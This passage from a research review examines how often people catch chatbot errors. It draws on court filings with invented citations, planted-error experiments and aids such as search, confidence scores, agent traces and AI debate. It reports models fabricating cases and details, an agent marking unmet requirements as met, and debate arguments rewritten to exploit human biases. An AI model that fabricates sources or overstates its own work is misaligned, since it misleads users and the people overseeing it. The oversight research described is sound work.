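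Judges' own staff can make the same mistake. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a new judge for a Mississippi case after the first judge issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and included statements from fictitious people. The first judge called the errors clerical. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert.

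The mix of errors in the database may partly reflect how easy each kind is to catch. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 of these errors by the company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A search shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read and understand the decision to find out that a brief has misdescribed it. A person without legal training may be able to do only the search. Misdescriptions could therefore be more common in filings than in the database.

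Bad legal advice can also do harm when no invented case ends up in a filing. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* mentions an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. If this is true, she was like Goldman's novice, with two sources of advice that disagreed and little ability to judge between them.

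The database does not clearly show whether the problem is growing. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be right if cases peaked early in the year. The fall could mean that lawyers check more, that newer models generate fewer fake cases, or that judges have grown tired of writing about them.

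### Why counts of noticed errors give no detection rate

Students' accounts and corrections in chats come from errors that users noticed, while court decisions come mostly from errors that users missed.

| Record | Errors it contains | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Students' accounts | E·s·r | Those that students missed or didn't mention |
| Corrections in chats | E·s·w | Those that users missed or didn't write about |
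| Court decisions | E·(1 − s)·a | Those that filers removed and those that nobody caught |

*Here r is the share of noticed errors that students report, w the share that users write about, and a the share of errors in filings that someone else catches and a court discusses. The last row ignores people who notice an error and file it anyway.*

Each record supplies one number that depends on three unknown ones, so it is compatible with many detection rates. For example, if opponents and judges catch half of all faulty filings and courts write about each one caught, the 587 American lawyer cases imply that about 1,174 faulty filings got past the lawyers who submitted them. Lawyers would then have caught 41% of the drafts with invented material if they had received 2,000 such drafts, and 99% if they had received 100,000.

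The split between lawyers and people representing themselves is equally hard to interpret, because comparing the two groups' detection rates requires knowing how many faulty drafts each received and how closely opponents read each group's filings. Many filings probably involve AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers saw signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases.

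Checking a random sample of filings instead of waiting for complaints could reduce the problem. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider software that might make this practical, at least for invented cases. A sample would show how many errors reach the courts, including those nobody has noticed. It still wouldn't show how many the filers had caught and removed beforehand. To measure a detection rate, a researcher has to know which answers are wrong before the user sees them.

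## What people do when the answer they are given is wrong

Experimenters can plant errors in answers so that they know in advance which ones are wrong. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people followed a large share of the planted errors. There is much less evidence on whether people follow more planted errors when a question is hard or the subject is new to them, and the claim that errors concentrate where users cannot check them depends on that.

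### Film details and "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put six questions to 3,132 people in five experiments, such as what colour the turtle is in Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo*. They chose small visual details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would make something up. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films, their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on different attempts. The expected answer was a sea monster or a griffin, and the researchers also accepted a bird.

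Participants could always answer "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. In Study 1a, people without access to the model did this for 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with three recorded answers per question and showed one at random. The rate was then 44% for people without access to the recorded answers and 3% for people with access.

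The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The other half had no money at stake. Study 3 repeated the terms at every question, in case people had forgotten them. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results.

| Study | Without advice: right / wrong / "I don't know" | With advice: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
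|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 28% / 55% / 17% | 10% / 89% / 1% |
| 2, paid | 33% / 46% / 21% | 17% / 81% / 2% |
| 3, unpaid | 28% / 40% / 32% | 11% / 88% / 2% |
| 3, paid | 27% / 32% / 41% | 16% / 76% / 8% |
| 4, unpaid | 27% / 38% / 35% | 7% / 92% / 1% |
| 4, paid | 27% / 34% / 39% | 14% / 79% / 7% |

*Calculated from the shares of right answers and of "I don't know" that Marcoccia and colleagues report. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

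People gave far more wrong answers with advice, partly in place of "I don't know" and partly in place of right answers. Payment helped only a little. In Study 3, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions and declined to answer 8% of them, compared with 5.3 questions and 2% for unpaid participants. But paid participants without advice declined to answer 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when advice was available, but they found no clear sign of this.

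Confidence may explain why money didn't help more. By the earlier formula for guessing, when the penalty equals the reward, answering is worthwhile if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in their answers. Unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without advice and 76 with it. Paid participants with advice averaged 74, although they got only 17% of the questions right. If these ratings roughly match the chances people would have given themselves, answering seemed worthwhile to them, and a penalty could do little until something lowered their confidence. But at the rates in Study 3, a paid participant would lose an average of 36 cents over the six questions with advice, and 3 cents without it.

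Participants may have been delegating sensibly. The researchers argue otherwise because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and people whose own chatbot is usually right could reasonably expect the same here. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest, which was about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments therefore measure how readily people follow a wrong answer, but they don't show that people were foolish to do so.

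These results also don't show how often people meet wrong answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to make the model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses become as rare when the advice is usually right.

The fall in right answers suggests that even people who could have answered correctly on their own followed the advice. Some of the right answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses, because the researchers accepted "a car" for the vehicle and "green" for the turtle. One of the three recorded suggestions about the turtle was "green", so a person who copied every suggestion would have got about 6% right. The unpaid group in Study 4 got 7% right, so hardly anyone in it can have rejected a wrong suggestion and given the right answer instead.

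The films ranged from *Bend It Like Beckham* to ones that few people outside Italy are likely to have seen. The researchers report that the effect held across this range, but they give no results for individual questions and did not record who had seen which film. People who had recently watched a film would surely be harder to persuade of a false detail, such as that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* plays in yellow.

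### Puzzles that people could have checked

A participant who has never seen *Momo* can only guess whether the advice about the turtle is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that people could have checked for themselves, seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

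In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In Study 1, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People can check the answer to a puzzle like the one about the bat in a few seconds by substituting it back in, but that doesn't protect them if they don't do it.

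The detection rate was also low because the chatbot made mistakes that people tend to make. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have reached it by themselves. Users have little reason to question a wrong answer that matches their own first thought. Studies comparing what people and models find difficult usually don't capture this overlap, because they record whether both fail on the same question but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

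Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer "cognitive surrender". Participants with a chatbot got 71% of the puzzles right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so they averaged 51%, slightly better than the 46% scored by people without one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be reasonable. The participants' confidence is harder to defend, because it averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without, and was not clearly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

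Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people follow wrong answers. In Study 2, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the wrong answers, and people without a time limit followed 75%. Incentives and feedback had more effect. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%.

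However, the same treatment also raised people's accuracy at solving a puzzle without the chatbot from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, treated participants got 46% right, 19 points below their unaided accuracy. The gap was only 12 points for untreated participants. Immediate feedback also requires someone who already knows the answers, and ordinary users don't have such a person.

People who suspect that a chatbot's answer is wrong still need another way to find the right one, and they don't always succeed. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Under time pressure, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 6% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 14% of the time.

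Participants also took a two-minute reasoning test. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.23 times the odds of following a wrong answer. At that rate, someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the wrong answers would follow about 48%. One standard deviation more trust in AI would instead raise the 80% to about 93%. Study 2 found no clear relation between test scores and following the chatbot, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice. When all three experiments were combined, high scorers were again better at rejecting wrong answers and solving the puzzle.

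High scorers presumably found the puzzles easier, so this is some evidence that people are less likely to notice a wrong answer when the question is harder for them. But it concerns reasoning ability rather than subject knowledge, and the main analyses don't compare the easier puzzles with the harder ones.

### When the user leaves out a symptom

In both sets of experiments, the wrong answer was prepared before the participant asked. In ordinary use, the answer also depends on what the user types. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. When given the full descriptions directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer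 than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources.

Most of this 60-point gap must come from how participants used the chatbot, not from a failure to notice its errors. A participant who pasted in the whole description and copied the reply would have been right about 95% of the time. Some participants told the chatbot too little, so its reply did not fit the case. Others received a reply that mentioned the right condition among several and did not choose it.

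Only the first problem produces errors that the user could have detected, and there the same lack of knowledge can both cause the error and keep her from noticing it. A person with a bad headache who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it, and won't notice that the reply doesn't take it into account. In the formula for the undetected share, e should therefore be the model's error rate on the question as this user would ask it. For people who know little about a subject, that rate could be well above the one measured with complete, carefully written questions.

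### Learners and experts facing wrong answers

To test whether knowledge protects people from wrong answers, researchers need to give the same wrong answers to people who know different amounts. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They programmed a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to make particular factual errors on the topics people were learning. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could ask it anything while they worked through practice problems. They could also check other sources, and could earn a small bonus by pressing a button to report a problem with an answer.

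According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Tiffany Li's university, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Other results suggest that many were misled, though some may have noticed an error and not reported it. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% among those whose chatbot made none.

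Errors reduced accuracy more among learners with less prior knowledge of statistics. That fits the claim, but Stevens doesn't mention that these learners reported fewer errors. The groups that did were people with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English. Prior knowledge may affect accuracy but not reporting because a learner who understands averages can solve a problem correctly even if she misses the chatbot's mistake. The participants were also all taking an introductory course, so their knowledge may have differed too little to affect reporting much.

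Learners' explanations fit the claim better. Some checked the chatbot only when an answer conflicted with what they already knew. This saves effort and works well for someone who knows the subject. A beginner who has never heard of a standard deviation has no knowledge for the answer to conflict with, so she never checks, and one with a mistaken idea may accept a wrong answer because it matches what she believes. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them.

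Whether people notice an error also depends on its kind. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which shorter answers helped learners detect errors that contained logical fallacies. A reader can find a flaw in an argument without knowing the subject, but she can't recognize a wrong formula if she has never seen the right one. Shorter answers did not lead learners to consult other sources more.

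*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an expert in the field and a non-expert who develops language models judged the same answer about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer gave plausible details, including that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. Both people noticed that important information was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer had the order of the tests wrong.

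In the second part of the study, ten other scientists assessed answers about their own papers. They noticed incorrect and incomplete statements without help, but a list of 20 common types of error appeared to help them find subtle inventions and faulty citations they had overlooked. The sample was small, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure a detection rate. Still, if scientists can miss invented details about their own papers, knowing the subject isn't enough, and they also have to look for errors.

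### Nurses and doctors

Health workers often know a lot about a case without being sure of the diagnosis. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases. Each came with a diagnosis and a recommendation drafted by GPT-4, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then learned whether it was correct.

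The 68 participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They accepted 84% of the right ones, so they could tell right from wrong to some extent. These figures count 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Excluding those decisions, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 participants accepted it. Average trust in the recommendation fell sharply at that point, before anyone had learned that it was wrong.

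Across all cases, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A person may doubt a recommendation and still accept it because it sounds plausible or she has nothing better to suggest. Users' trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do with an answer.

The nurses and physicians also rated how hard each case would be to diagnose without AI. They trusted the recommendation about half a point less on cases they rated harder. This counts against a simple version of the claim, in which people become more credulous as problems get too hard for them. But in the checking survey by Zhou and colleagues, people did not reject more answers as questions got harder.

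People can become warier without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a nurse rejects 50% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones on easy cases, and 55% and 40% on hard ones (invented figures). On hard cases she catches a slightly larger share of the errors, but she is much worse at telling good advice from bad, and her extra caution mostly leads her to reject good advice. To judge whether scrutiny works on hard questions, a study has to report both rates.

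An exploratory analysis suggests that something like this may have happened in the pilot. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was about 0.33 points smaller on harder cases, and about 0.70 points larger among people with more than ten years' experience. Both results support a subtler version of the claim, that people may trust the AI less on hard cases and still find it harder to tell which of its answers are wrong.

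Choudhury and colleagues rightly treat these results as ideas for further research. They tested six such differences in a small sample, and measured how much trust participants reported rather than whether they accepted the recommendations. Of the 38 most experienced participants, 25 were in the group that had a time limit and saw different cases from the other group. Participants also rated difficulty after seeing the recommendation, so an odd recommendation could have made a case look hard. Diagnosis isn't ordinarily a nurse's job, so the study may underestimate how well people catch errors in work they do every day.

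The evidence on specialists is mixed. Choudhury and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse. Many radiologists repeatedly followed the advice, as did many physicians with less expertise in radiology. The 223 dermatologists in a study by Küper and colleagues (2025) relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, and mostly trusted their own judgment. But they were classifying images in their own field, which is quite different from judging a chatbot's written answer. Specialist training probably makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but some specialists still follow it.

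### How the experiments compare

Three of the studies include people who received no planted errors, so their effects can go on a common scale.

| Study | Right without planted errors | Right with them | Share of right answers lost | Compares easy and hard questions? | Compares people by what they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, unpaid | 27% | 7% | 73% | No | No |
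| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 46% | 32% | 31% | No | Only by reasoning ability |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 60–66% | 25–30% | About 56% | No | Yes, within one course |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | By perceived difficulty | By years of experience |

*The fourth column is the fall in accuracy divided by accuracy without planted errors, using midpoints for Li and colleagues.*

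The loss in Shaw and Nave's experiment looks small mainly because participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points, which is 59% of what it would have been. On that basis, wrong answers reduced the number of puzzles or questions people got right by more than half in all three studies.

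The losses are also largest for the film questions, which had the lowest success rate, and smallest for the statistics problems, which had the highest. This order fits the claim, but it is weak evidence because the tasks, participants and rewards all differed, and the successful statistics learners had a working chatbot to help them.

The table leaves out Bean and colleagues because they planted no errors. It also leaves out the survey by Zhou and colleagues because it did not comparably measure accuracy without the model's answers. That survey is the only study here that deliberately compared the same kinds of question across a wide range of difficulty, and its results suggest that people detect a smaller share of errors as questions get harder. The other experiments mostly show that the detection rate is low, ranging from statistics learners who reported about 15% of errors to nurses and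 physicians who rejected 50% of wrong recommendations.

None of these studies gave beginners and experts the same easy and hard questions, with the same wrong answers, and recorded how many right and wrong answers each group rejected. This stronger test would show whether people miss more errors on hard questions because of the questions themselves or because they know too little about the subject. If they know too little, experts would easily catch the same errors.

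## Does help with checking work for people who do not know the subject?

If people miss errors because they know too little about a subject, an aid to checking might make up for what they don't know. A bilingual friend would supply the knowledge that the sender of the Spanish letter lacks. A reminder to compare the dates in the two versions would also help, because the number 14 looks the same in both languages. A second page of Spanish explaining why the translation is right wouldn't help, because she couldn't read that either. Aids for chatbot users can likewise supply missing knowledge or direct users to details they can check, but some turn out mostly to add explanations that users can't check either.

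### Searching the web

A search engine is the most obvious aid, since it is free and most users know how to use one. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers, chosen at random, were wrong. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

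People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Those who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries in search results, did better overall, but with no clear benefit when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters most. The overall advantage also came from differences between people, as the same person did no better on questions where she used AI sources more than usual. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative to web search, but their results give little reason to expect this to catch errors.

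The experiment could have missed a real benefit of searching, because participants chose whether to search and may have searched more when a question confused them. However, the choice seems to have depended more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong.

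The questions were also a hard test of search, because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict. For each wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who looked for a page that agreed with the chatbot could often find one.

On one question, the chatbot wrongly answered that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. A reader who finds a 2006 study of elephants and a 2001 study of bottlenose dolphins can settle this by comparing the dates. Participants did worst on a question that asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, while the researchers' answer was 2009, when France officially recognised it as a basic right. To choose between these, a reader has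 to know what counts as recognising a basic right, and a search mainly turns up more law to interpret.

Feeling familiar with a topic didn't protect people from the chatbot's errors either. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their familiarity one standard deviation higher had about 0.64 times the odds of answering correctly. A user who skips the search because she thinks she knows the subject may therefore be skipping it when a wrong answer is more likely to mislead her.

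Longer research did not solve the problem in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online, and answered about 74% correctly.

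Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have got 36 of the 48 questions right, and these participants averaged between 35 and 36 after around 16 hours of research each. Each question had only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer always gave the right one. The participants must therefore have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may feel she has confirmed the conclusion.

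Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed in a single word. The list suggested looking up both words, *klaku* and *krixa*. That suggestion is very helpful to someone who doesn't know Lojban, because a dictionary shows that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream".

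Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson's research in a productive direction, and people with the list of suggestions did no better (73%) than people without it (74%). To write a good list, the model has to identify which part of its answer is likely to be wrong, and a model that could reliably do this might not have made the error.

Skill at searching may still matter. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A group of ten is far too small to show why those two did better.

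### Showing how sure the model is

A chatbot could instead display how likely it is to be right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays with 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it, with a score for each, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. The fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

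| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

*Estimates from Villavicencio and colleagues. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant.*

None of the displays clearly helped. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often overall, and the table suggests this included agreeing with its errors. The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant didn't verify the answers because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

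The scores themselves may be part of the problem, since language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. The researchers kept such scores in the experiment because current methods produce them. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the AI when it was wrong, while the more impersonal "there is uncertainty" was less effective. Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the AI in that experiment were still less accurate overall than people without it.

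This kind of test also limits how much even a perfectly accurate confidence score could help. On a question with two options, someone who doesn't know the subject should accept the model's answer whether it is 95% or 60% likely to be right. The score changes the best choice only if it falls below 50% or leads the person to look for more information.

Outside an experiment, the difference between a score of 95% and one of 60% can matter a lot because the user can do something other than act on the answer, such as call a pharmacist. By the earlier comparison of gains and losses, acting on the answer makes sense at 95% if the possible loss is less than 19 times the gain, but at 60% only if it is less than 1.5 times the gain. The user needs no medical knowledge to apply this rule. So I think an accurate score would be one of the more useful aids for a layperson, but an experiment that makes participants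 choose an answer can't measure most of its value.

Shaded words give a layperson less to act on. If the model is unsure of a word in a sentence about listeria, the shading shows her which word to look up, but she still has to find and understand a source.

### Showing what an agent did

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by visiting websites and comparing prices. Many agents provide a *trace*, a record of their steps, so that users can see where an answer came from. Checking a trace may require little specialist knowledge but a lot of patience.

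In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Participants found the agent's traces long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the answer.

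The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. A tick marks a requirement as met, a question mark as unknown, and a cross as contradicted. Another 12 people judged four results with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of only two judgments out of 48.

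The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with the old interface and 13 of the 24 with the new one. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer right results. When they did find an error, they found it faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong result was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

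The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick.

Many participants checked arithmetic and compared the text with screenshots, which are good checks for people who don't know the subject. It was harder to tell whether the agent had overlooked something. In the earlier study, an agent looking for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website usually failed because it didn't scroll to the section that contained them. A trace lists the pages an agent visited, so a user has to know the website, or visit it herself, to notice what is missing.

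The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but there is no obvious reason to expect people who know less about agents to do better.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A model can also list possible flaws in a proposed answer, a method called *critique*. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers mostly study these methods as ways of supervising future AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but a chatbot user who doesn't know the subject is already in the same position as those supervisors.

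*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains the hope behind debate. In many subjects, it may be easier to point out a flaw in a false statement than to verify a true one. If so, the side with the right answer has an advantage even when the judge couldn't have found the flaw alone. Suppose an English letter says the clinic is on the 14th, but the translation says the 15th. If one side points this out, the sender can confirm it in seconds, although she wouldn't have known to look for it.

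The same debate could go badly if the error were a wrong verb form. One side would claim that the verb turns an invitation into an order, the other would deny it, and the sender would have to judge an argument about Spanish grammar. Debate therefore helps most when it narrows the disagreement to something the judge can verify. *FindTheFlaws* also warns that training models to win debates could favour the answer that is easier to defend over the one more likely to be true, and that this may happen more often as questions get harder.

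Critiques from a model have helped people on tasks where they can check the criticism. According to *FindTheFlaws*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a model's critiques of a summary identified about 50% more flaws than people working alone. If the criticism is that a summary leaves out an important event, for instance, the reader can look for the event in the original text. A reader checking a criticism of a medical answer may have no text that would settle the matter.

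In another experiment for *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, chosen so that participants would have little knowledge to draw on. Before getting any help, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. All of them could then question GPT-3.5, half after reading arguments for both options. Accuracy rose to 73% for those who had read the arguments and 69% for the others. The difference was not clear enough to show that the arguments helped overall, and neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's original answers.

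The arguments did help when the model's original answer was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, but it concerns the errors that a check is supposed to catch. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right despite the model's original error. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got contradictory statements from it, combined useful information from its answers to several questions, or both.

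People who don't know a subject can still spot a contradiction, so questioning a chatbot is reasonable for them to try. It will probably work less well with better models, which may contradict themselves less often while still being wrong. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong arguments more consistent.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that these people may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, a strategy that catches no errors on the questions they don't know. In a new analysis of the data, people who exchanged more messages with the chatbot about general-knowledge questions were less likely to be right.

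More recent results with people are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. People without expertise chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single copy of the model argued for one statement, which was equally likely to be true or false, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

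This is the best evidence here that an aid can help people who don't know a subject. Still, the people who read a debate picked the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part in this comparison, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They had started below 50%, so debate may have corrected false beliefs without making people reliable judges. Combining several judges' votes, with different weights, gave 65% accuracy, but someone using a chatbot alone can't do that.

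Good rhetoric can also win a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

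No technique had a clear effect on its own. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. But the stories required no specialist knowledge. A reader could in principle see that a conclusion about the butler didn't follow from the evidence. She would find this harder in a debate about surgery, where jargon might also impress her more.

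*FindTheFlaws* describes another approach, in which developers train a model to write solutions that a less capable checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this made solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check but somewhat less accurate. School mathematics suits this approach because most adults can follow each step if it is clearly written.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

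Many users would ask a second chatbot instead of using a debate. Its agreement is evidence that the first chatbot is right only if the second would be less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says.

Suppose two chatbots each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each question has one right and three wrong options. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 questions and both be wrong on about four. They will choose the same wrong option on about one of those four. So when they agree, they are wrong only about 2% of the time, and they disagree on nearly 19 of the first chatbot's 20 errors.

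Now suppose both chatbots get the same 12 questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on nine of them. They are both right on 72 questions, so they agree on 81, and nine of those shared answers are wrong. Disagreement exposes only 11 of the first chatbot's 20 errors. All of these figures are invented. Even when the two disagree, the user has to work out which one is right.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which model that is.

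Choosing chatbots from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors. Replacing both chatbots with better ones could therefore reduce their errors but make agreement a weaker check on those that remain.

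Models can also express high confidence in errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All of the models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 shared an error with a Claude model, both were often highly confident. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and flawed questions could explain some of the overlap.

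### Letting the model decline

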